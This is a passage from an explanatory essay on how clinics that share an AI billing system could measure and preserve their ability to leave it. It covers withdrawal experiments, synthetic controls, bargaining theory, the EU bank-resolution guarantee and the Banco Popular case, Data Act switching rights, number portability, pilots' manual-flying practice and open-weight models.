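METR is considering several other designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the lottery's result. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them from holding tasks back. METR could also randomise people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect. Fixed tasks seem the most useful for a clinic, which could give its clerks a similar batch of claims every year.

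### What each method measures

A test on single tasks doesn't show what happens when a whole clinic stops using the system. Other methods remove the system for longer or from more people, or look for clinics that never had it, and these methods estimate different things.

| Method | What it estimates for Ash |
|---|---|
| Randomised withdrawal | Earnings if Ash left now |
| Outage | Earnings while Ash waits for the system to come back |
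| Ban | Earnings if every clinic in the area had to stop now |
| Group kept off from the start | Earnings if Ash had never joined but others had |
| Synthetic control | The same, using clinics that chose to stay out |
| Records made at entry | What Ash could earn alone on the day it joined |

In a *randomised withdrawal*, a lottery picks some current users to stop using the system. If Ash gets 60 a year with the system and 10 without it, it would lose 12.5 by stopping for three months. A trial with ten clinics like Ash would have to pay 125 just to cover their losses. Clinics that expected to lose more than the compensation would refuse, much as METR's developers did.

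A short withdrawal can make leaving the system look worse or better than it would be. A clinic that will get the system back in April won't hire a billing clerk in January, which makes leaving look worse, but it can also postpone difficult work until April, which makes leaving look better. A trial lasting a year or more would reduce both problems and show how fast earnings recover, but it would cost much more.

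Outages offer a free test of how people work without the system, and nobody can decline to take part. The call-centre study described earlier used them to show that workers had kept some of what they learned. But a short outage can understate how much a firm depends on the system. If the system fails for an afternoon, Ash's clerks can put the claims aside and send them the next morning. Ash loses almost nothing, even though a year without the system would ruin it.

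A government ban removes a system from everyone in a country at once, including people who would never volunteer to go without it. Italy's data-protection authority caused such a loss of access in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries, who kept access. But ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so few Italians had had time to lose a skill, and they could use a VPN to get round the block. An interruption like this can show how people cope with suddenly losing a new tool, but not how ten years of use has changed them.

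### Finding a clinic that never joined

Estimating the 45 requires knowing how clinics like Ash have done outside the system. If more clinics want to join than the provider can take on at first, it can choose by lottery which ones wait. The clinics still waiting five years later show what the members would probably have earned without joining.

This comparison is misleading if the members' use of the system hurts the clinics still waiting. Suppose the lottery admits 20 of the 41 clinics in the earlier example, where each clinic that joins lowers what the rest can earn outside. The members earn 29.9 each, and the 21 clinics outside earn 30 each. The trial would show the system making almost no difference, even though every clinic earned 40 before the system arrived.

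The 30 is roughly what a member would earn if it alone had stayed out. To find out what clinics would earn if nobody nearby had the system, the lottery would have to choose between whole regions. (The social-media experiment made a similar distinction when it asked students about quitting alone and about a shutdown for everyone.)

If nobody ran a lottery, the clinics outside the system are those that chose to stay out, and they may differ from Ash in ways that affect their earnings. A *synthetic control* is meant to correct for this by combining several outside clinics into an imitation of Ash. Suppose Ash earned 40 in each of the three years before it joined. Over the same years, two outside clinics, Cedar and Elm, earned 30, 32 and 34, and 50, 48 and 46, respectively. Their average matches Ash's earnings in every year. If Cedar now earns 38 and Elm earns 52, the estimate of what Ash would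 earn without the system is their average, 45.

Three matching years could be a coincidence, though, and the estimate would miss anything that happened only to Ash, as an index of distant clinics would. The estimate also gets worse if Elm joins the system, because Cedar alone is a poor match for Ash. If Cedar joins too, there is nothing left to average.

### What to record on the day of entry

Records from the day Ash joins give the frozen baseline directly. They could include its accounts for the previous few years, written quotes from other providers, and a list of similar clinics to track. They should also include a test of the clerks working by hand, because the puzzle experiment found that people's results with AI overstate how well they will do alone.

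Suppose the clerks coded 200 claims in 20 hours when Ash joined and got 190 right. Ten years later, they need 50 hours for a similar batch and get 120 right. Ash now has evidence of a decline that it could not have reconstructed from memory. The evidence is imperfect because insurers will have changed their codes, so the old batch tests obsolete rules and a new one may be harder. The records also don't show how good the clerks would be today if Ash had never joined, since they might have got worse anyway.

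### When everyone uses AI

All of these methods get weaker as AI spreads. Fewer clinics remain without AI to serve as comparisons, and those that do become less typical. More people refuse to be in a group without AI. The work also changes. Some developers in METR's study said they now attempted different kinds of tasks because of what AI agents do well, and some said the quality of the result depended on whether they had AI. Completion times with and without AI are then no longer measured on the same work.

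Entry records still exist after all this, but they become harder to use. An insurer that has redesigned its claims for software may not accept claims a clerk prepares by hand, however skilled she is.

Ash's current outside option may become easier to measure, because its best alternative would then be another AI provider, which Ash can ask for a quote. If switching to a rival would leave Ash with 35 a year, after fees and moving costs, its outside option is 35 regardless of what its clerks have forgotten.

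The never-joined baseline becomes harder to define over time. A clinic that had turned this system down would probably have joined another, so the natural comparison is with users of rival systems. But their clerks may also have forgotten how to code claims. Comparing Ash with them would show whether this system made Ash more dependent than its rivals would have, but would not detect any loss that all such systems cause.

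### Can the system simply ask?

Ash might know things about its own prospects that no outsider can measure, so the system could ask Ash what it would earn by leaving. But a party has a reason to exaggerate, a problem already on Critch's list of open problems. A system can try to design its questions and its rule for dividing the money so that a party does best by answering honestly. Van Damme and Lang (2024) show in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* that this approach has limits.

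Suppose the system knows that Birch could earn 40 alone but doesn't know Ash's figure, which is either 10 or 40. Nash's formula gives Ash 45 if it reports 10 and 60 if it reports 40. Ash will therefore report 40 even if it could earn only 10 alone.

The system can stop this by making the higher report risky. Suppose that when Ash reports 40, the system refuses to serve the clinics that year with probability q, and Ash has to fall back on its real alternative. If its real figure is 10, it expects

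(1 − q) × 60 + q × 10 = 60 − 50q

from lying and 45 from telling the truth. Honesty pays once q reaches 0.3. An Ash that can really earn 40 still does better by saying so, because it expects 54. But in that case the clinics lose the whole benefit of the system 30% of the time. That benefit is 40 a year, so the average loss is 12.

Van Damme and Lang prove that the system can't avoid this kind of waste. In their model, two players know what each possible agreement is worth to both of them, but only the player itself knows its payoff from disagreement. Everyone knows that some agreement would be better for both than disagreement. The theorem applies when every combination of these private payoffs is possible and the players can trade gains one for one, as the clinics can when they divide 120. Under these conditions, if a rule makes honesty an equilibrium and never ends in disagreement, each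 player's expected payoff must be the same whatever its private payoff is. An efficient system therefore can't give Ash more, on average, when its alternative is better.

This is easy to see when knowing one clinic's alternative doesn't help you predict the other's. If no report carried a risk of disagreement, Ash would always make the one with the highest expected share.

The theorem also holds when the alternatives are related, which is more surprising. Suppose Ash usually has a poor alternative when Birch has a good one. Checking Ash's report against Birch's still doesn't help the system, because the total is fixed at 120, so whatever one clinic gains from the reports, the other loses. In a game like that, each clinic can choose its reports so that it is guaranteed a certain average, and the two guaranteed averages add up to 120. Ash can secure its guaranteed amount whatever its real alternative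 is. If it got more than that with some alternatives, Birch would get less than its own guaranteed amount, which Birch can prevent.

The result can fail with three players whose alternatives are related. Van Damme and Lang construct an example in which an efficient rule does respond to those alternatives, so a system with forty clinics might be able to check some reports against others. Adding players doesn't help if their alternatives are unrelated. The result can also fail when the players can't trade gains one for one and each has at least three possible alternatives.

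A system that tolerates a little waste can respond slightly to Ash's report. With a 2% risk of refusal after the higher report, it could give Ash about 1 more for reporting 40 than for reporting 10. Van Damme and Lang don't find this attractive, because players who see that disagreement hurts them both will want to renegotiate. If Ash expects the system to give in and serve the clinics, the threat of refusal won't keep Ash honest.

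The theorem is about claims that nobody can check. An efficient system can respond to evidence, such as a written offer from another provider or a supervised test of the clerks. A constant 60/60 split also satisfies the theorem, and it doesn't require Ash to reveal anything.

The model also assumes that Ash knows how well it would do without the system, but after ten years it may not. METR warns that developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable. A clinic that has never tried a month without the system may be just as wrong about what would happen if it gave the system up.

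### A no-worse-off guarantee for bank creditors

The European Union already has a guarantee of this kind for failing banks. When a large bank fails, the authorities can quickly sell or restructure it, a process called *resolution*, instead of sending it through ordinary insolvency. Resolution can wipe out investors who might have recovered something from a liquidation, so the law promises that no shareholder or creditor will be worse off than under normal insolvency proceedings. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles such banks, calls this the "no creditor worse off" principle in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2018).

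For each investor, the compensation is

what insolvency would have paid − what resolution paid,

if that is more than zero. The money comes from a fund that the banking industry finances.

Under the rules, the valuer must work out the first figure as if the bank had entered insolvency on the day of the resolution decision, with no extraordinary state help, and must include the cost of the proceedings. The valuer may use only facts that existed and that someone could reasonably have known on that day, and must explain the main assumptions and how much the result depends on them. The valuer must also be legally separate from the bank and the authorities, have no conflicting interests, and have enough staff and expertise to do the work without relying on either.

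The case of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, tested these rules. On 7 June 2017 the Board put it into resolution, and Banco Santander bought it for €1. Holders of its shares and of certain junior debts lost everything. The accounting firm Deloitte, which the Board had hired two weeks earlier, then estimated what these investors would have received if the bank had been liquidated instead.

Deloitte started from a balance sheet with €126.3 billion of assets and considered three speeds of liquidation, because a slower sale usually brings better prices. The table gives the range from Deloitte's worst case to its best, as the Single Resolution Board (2020) reported in its final decision.

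| Length of liquidation | Money recovered | Loss to ordinary unsecured creditors | Recovered by the wiped-out investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | €95.1–99.3 billion | 54–33% | Nothing |
| 3 years | €97.6–101.5 billion | 44–24% | Nothing |
| 7 years | €100.5–104.1 billion | 33–13% | Nothing |

The estimates differ by as much as €9 billion, but this didn't affect the answer. Insolvency law sets the order in which creditors are paid, and the wiped-out investors ranked below the ordinary unsecured creditors, who would have lost money even in the best case. Deloitte also left out the damage that liquidating such a large bank would have done to the Spanish economy, and that damage would probably have reduced recoveries further.

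The Board published a preliminary decision not to pay and invited the investors to comment. It received 2,856 submissions and asked Deloitte to assess the objections to its own report. In March 2020 the Board confirmed that it would pay nothing. Investors sued, questioning among other things whether Deloitte was independent. In its first ruling on such a decision, the EU's General Court dismissed their cases in November 2023, finding that the method was correct and the valuation had no manifest errors, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Resolution of Banco Popular* (2023).

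The investors kept their other rights alongside the guarantee. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Banco Popular* (2025) reports that people who had sued Banco Popular before its resolution, to cancel their investments or win damages, can enforce the resulting rights against Santander.

### What an AI equivalent would need

Deloitte had a much easier job than anyone valuing Ash's alternative would have. Its hypothetical liquidation began on a known day, and it had a balance sheet from the evening before. The law determined who would sell the assets and who would be paid first. To estimate Ash's never-joined baseline, a valuer would have to start with the clinic as it was ten years ago and imagine every year since.

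An equivalent for shared AI systems would therefore have to begin on the day a clinic joins. The contract would define the alternative as precisely as insolvency law does, specifying whether Ash is assumed to work by hand or with another provider, and whether the other clinics are assumed to still have the system. A neutral third party would keep the entry records so that neither Ash nor the provider could revise them later. If the guarantee used the never-joined baseline, the contract would also name comparison clinics, preferably in regions the system hasn't reached.

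It would also need a rule about hindsight. The banks' rule, which tells the valuer to ignore later events, would work for a frozen baseline. But a never-joined baseline has to use what actually happened, such as whether a new hospital opened, so the valuer would need to look at later events and decide which ones the system caused.

The clinics and the provider should choose the valuer before a dispute arises. The valuer would need access to the system's logs, which could show when Ash's clerks last coded each kind of claim by hand. An AI valuer running on the provider's own model would be hard to call independent. It would also be better for a second expert to review any objections than for the valuer to judge criticism of its own work.

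In the Banco Popular case, every scenario gave the same result, so nobody had to decide what to do when the answer is unclear. Ash's case is unlikely to be as clear. If the valuer estimates that Ash would have earned between 30 and 55 had it never joined, and the system paid it 45, Ash may be owed up to 10 or nothing at all. The contract would have to specify who gets the benefit of the doubt. Arguably, Ash should get it if the provider failed to keep the records that would have narrowed the range.

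Somebody also has to pay, and a fund that all providers contribute to, like the banks' fund, would protect Ash even if its own provider went out of business. The process would also have to be faster than it was for Banco Popular, where the Board took almost three years to reach its final decision and the first court ruling came more than six years after the resolution. A clinic trying to operate on 10 a year would probably have closed by then, so it would need provisional payments while the valuer worked.

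## What keeps alternatives usable?

A guarantee that pays Ash 40 a year doesn't preserve Ash's ability to work without the system. If the provider went bankrupt, the payments would stop and Ash would have only the 10 it could earn alone. Other measures are meant to preserve the alternative itself, such as making records easier to move or having clerks practise coding claims by hand. Each lowers only some of the costs of leaving and takes resources to maintain.

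### The right to move data

Since 12 September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given customers of cloud storage, online software and similar services a right to switch provider, according to Pinsent Masons' *The New Switching Regime*. Under the Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a contract can require at most two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to complete the move and must keep the service running in the meantime. If it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months. Ash could expect to leave in about three months, or nine in a difficult case.

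Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge a customer for the costs the provider incurs in the switch. From that date it may not charge for switching, but fixed-term contracts can still include proportionate penalties for leaving early. In the earlier example, leaving cost Ash 60, including an exit fee of 15. Suppose a standard export format cuts the cost of moving Ash's records from 16 to 6. If the exit fee is a switching charge, it disappears and the total falls to 35. If it is a penalty for ending a long contract early, it may survive, in which case the total falls only to 50. Both totals include 29 for rebuilding links with insurers and retraining the clerks.

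The new system may also work less well. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as servers, have to help the customer reach "functional equivalence", meaning comparable results on the features that both services offer. Providers of finished software must supply free interfaces and machine-readable data, but the customer and the new provider have to do the remaining work. The ban on switching charges doesn't apply to a service if the provider built most of its main features for one customer and doesn't sell it widely. Temporary test versions are exempt from all the switching rules.

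Some of the EU Data Act's switching rules may change. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a compromise text that would exempt smaller software providers from most switching duties under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. The text would also expressly allow early termination penalties. It does not settle whether switching lets a customer end a fixed-term contract early or only move its data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that EU governments had agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament were to begin once its members had agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

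### Do the rules reach a shared AI system?

The Data Act covers services that give customers on-demand access to a flexible, shared pool of computing resources. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) offers guidance but says its views are not authoritative. According to Oxford Law Blogs, this guidance suggests that some online software falls outside the definition. Its example is music streaming, because customers pay to receive music, not to use configurable computing resources.

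Oxford Law Blogs finds a "graduated picture" for generative AI. A business that pays per use for direct access to a model looks much like any other cloud customer. But a provider that handles Ash's billing from start to finish could argue that Ash is buying finished claims, much as a listener buys music.

Sharing also complicates switching. The Act's preamble describes customers who share equipment but whose data the provider processes separately, whereas Ash and Birch have pooled their appointments. If they signed a single contract, they might also count as a single customer, and Ash might need Birch's consent to switch. Their agreement with each other could avoid this by giving each clinic the right to export its records at any time.

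If the Act does apply, Ash can take at least the data it put into the system and the data that came out, including data generated jointly through its use. The provider can keep its trade secrets and other intellectual property. The table applies these rules to what Ash has built up over ten years. Some of it may have gone into *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a customer's own examples.

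| What Ash has built up | Can Ash take it? |
|---|---|
| Patient and claims records | Yes |
| Prompts that its staff wrote | Probably, as input data |
| Its clerks' corrections, used for fine-tuning | Probably, as input data |
| Custom software and settings | Yes, if Ash may use them outside the contract |
| The fine-tuned model | Probably not, if it contains the provider's property |
| Clerks' habits and skills | No file contains them |

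The corrections may be the most valuable item after the records. Ash can't take what the model learned from them, but it could use them to train a rival's model. Ash would have to pay for that training and check the results, since a prompt or example that helps one model may not help another.

### What happened when phone numbers became portable

Telephone customers once lost their number when they changed companies, which was especially costly for businesses that had advertised theirs. American toll-free numbers became portable in May 1993. Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, found that by then AT&T had already begun to reduce its margins on contracts with toll-free service relative to contracts without it.

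American mobile customers gained the ability to keep their numbers when switching carriers in November 2003. Park (2011), in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, found that within seven months, average prices had fallen by about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest. So portability can lower prices even for customers who don't switch. The speed of switching seems to matter too. Lyons (2006) compared countries in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* and found that prices fell where switching took five days or less, but found no clear effect where it took longer.

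The Data Act allows months for switching. A phone number works the same way on every network, but Ash's records are much harder to move because a new system has to interpret ten years of claims. The telephone studies give good reason to expect some benefit from portability, but the benefit to Ash would probably be smaller than those studies suggest.

### Planning to leave

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. A bank must identify alternatives and plan how to move its data to another provider or bring the work in-house. It must also test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The EU's Data Act requires providers to help with a customer's exit strategy and supply the information it needs.

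Ash could combine a written plan with three other precautions. One is *escrow*, in which a third party keeps a copy of the provider's software and releases it to customers under agreed conditions, such as the provider's bankruptcy.

| Precaution | What it makes cheaper | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written exit plan | Organising the move | Staff time to update it | It goes out of date |
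| Second supplier | Connecting and testing a replacement | Another subscription and some data transfer | Both suppliers may depend on the same cloud company or model |
| Escrow | Carrying on after the provider fails | A yearly fee and regular deposits | It may not help if the provider only raises its prices |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Coping with an outage or the first weeks alone | Lost earnings | Staff can postpone difficult work until it ends |

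A copy of the software would be of little use to Ash without computers to run it and an engineer who understands it. Several clinics could share both. A second supplier helps most if it handles real claims all year, because Ash then knows the connection works. Even after January 2027, providers may charge for transferring data between services that a customer uses side by side, though only at cost.

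Rehearsing work without the system costs least early on. While Ash can still earn 40 a year alone and 60 with the system, a week without it costs Ash about 0.4. Once Ash can earn only 10 alone, the same week costs about 1. A clinic that waits until it is worried will therefore lose more income from each rehearsal, and may cancel it for that reason.

There seems to be little public evidence on whether firms with tested exit plans leave more cheaply than firms without them. A firm that rehearses its exit at least learns which tasks stop and which person everyone has to ask for help.

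### Practising without automation

Pilots have the same problem as Ash's clerks, since an autopilot does most of the routine flying but a person must be able to take over. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable. The agency warned that continuous use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. Manual flying takes some training time and attention, so airlines keep it to simulators and quiet periods of flight.

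In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land far more often, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots. This supports the idea that regular practice maintains manual flying skill, although the researchers didn't assign pilots to their routes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

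What people practise also matters. Automation seems to weaken pilots' diagnosis of problems more than their manual control. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had most trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. For Ash, typing in codes for twenty easy claims a month would probably preserve the wrong skill. Clerks should also work out why an insurer rejected a claim, with no suggestion from the system.

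Practice may not be enough. If AI caused the doctors' decline in the Polish colonoscopy study, working unaided nearly half the time didn't prevent it. Ash would need to give its clerks regular tests as well as practice, and more practice if their results got worse.

### Can competing AI systems protect a user?

If several providers want Ash's business, Ash may get good service even though none of them shares its goals. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. In one example, a doctor consults medical AI systems that each prefer drugs from the company that sponsors them. Every drug has only one maker, so if every maker sponsors a system, the biases cancel out on average.

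The general condition is that some weighted combination of the providers' goals comes close to the user's. Write u for the user's payoff from an outcome, U_i for provider i's payoff, w_i for weights that can't be negative, and c for a constant. Then for every outcome,

|w₁U₁ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ ε.

The user tries out all the systems and picks the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues show that in any equilibrium, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned system.

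To see why, suppose she did worse than that. Any provider could then win her over by offering what a perfectly aligned system would offer. In equilibrium no provider wants to, so each must like the present outcome at least as much. The present outcome must therefore also score at least as well on the weighted combination of their goals. That combination is within ε of the user's own goals, so she can't be more than 2ε worse off.

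This theorem gives little protection against dependence, because providers' interests in it don't cancel out. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, becoming dependent lowers Ash's payoff by 0.3, and every provider prefers dependent customers. Any weighted combination of the providers' payoffs is then at least as high when Ash is dependent as when Ash is independent. Whatever constant is added, the combination differs from Ash's payoff by at least 0.15 in one of the two outcomes. The theorem therefore allows a shortfall of 0.3, which is Ash's whole loss from dependence.

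The proof also assumes that the user is free to choose. If Ash loses s by switching, it will move to a rival only when the rival's offer is better by more than s. Ash could then be worse off by as much as s, even if ε were zero. Competition therefore protects Ash best when it first joins, and afterwards only to the extent that portability and practice keep s low.

Collina and colleagues assume that providers commit to how their systems will behave and that the user can judge them correctly. They also model one user, or many with the same goals, while Ash and Birch want different things from a shared system. In most of their simulations, which were small and had at most six providers, adding a second provider significantly improved the user's worst equilibrium. If this holds more widely, Ash could get much of the benefit of competition from a single credible rival.

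### A model that nobody can withdraw

An *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, gives Ash a different kind of alternative because its developer can't take back a copy Ash already has. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The gap on Epoch's index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

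How far open-weight models lag depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If so, the true lag could be closer to eight months.

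Even that gap would hardly matter for coding insurance claims if last year's best model could already do it well. Epoch also found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best systems within a year or less, so Ash may not need expensive hardware. Ash would still have to connect the model to its records, check its work and fix it when something broke. The four months measure how far behind the model is, so they are little help in estimating how long Ash would take to switch to it.

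Another AI system, open or closed, can restore Ash's bargaining power, but Ash would still depend on AI. If switching to a rival would leave Ash with 35 a year, as in the earlier example, and Birch's alternative is still 40, Ash's Nash share is 57.5. But if a fault, a cyberattack or a new law stopped both systems at once, Ash would have only the 10 its clerks could earn by hand. A clinic that mainly wants fair terms should probably pay for portability and a second supplier first. A clinic that has to keep treating patients when both systems are down also needs clerks who can work by hand.

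### Who should pay?

When some clinics can leave the shared AI system, the others benefit too. A provider that charges everyone the same price has to keep it low enough to retain the clinics most likely to leave. Clinics that still send paper claims give insurers a reason to keep accepting them, and clerks at those clinics can teach others to file on paper after the system fails.

Each clinic will therefore tend to spend too little on staying ready to leave. Suppose a provider would raise its annual fee by 2 for each of 40 clinics unless at least ten of them could leave within three months. Staying ready costs a clinic 5 a year. No clinic would pay 5 to save itself 2, but ten ready clinics would cost 50 and save the group 80. If all forty paid 1.25 into a fund that covered the ten, each would gain 0.75 a year. The arrangement fails if the provider can offer the ten a private discount and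 raise the fee for everyone else, so the clinics would also need a rule that all members get the same terms.

Birch has less reason to contribute under yearly bargaining, because Ash can use its readiness against Birch and both may waste money on upkeep. If the clinics settle the split between themselves first, Ash can use its readiness only against the provider, and Birch gains from it.

The provider should pay for whatever it controls, such as export tools and documented formats, because it can build them once for everyone and would otherwise profit from neglecting them. The Data Act's ban on switching charges works roughly this way. Providers will probably recover some of the cost through their ordinary fees, but that spreads it across all customers, including those who stay and get better terms because others can leave. A provider would have little reason to train clerks well in working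 by hand, so the clinics could collect a levy for this training through the system's fees and let an independent body spend the money and test the clerks.
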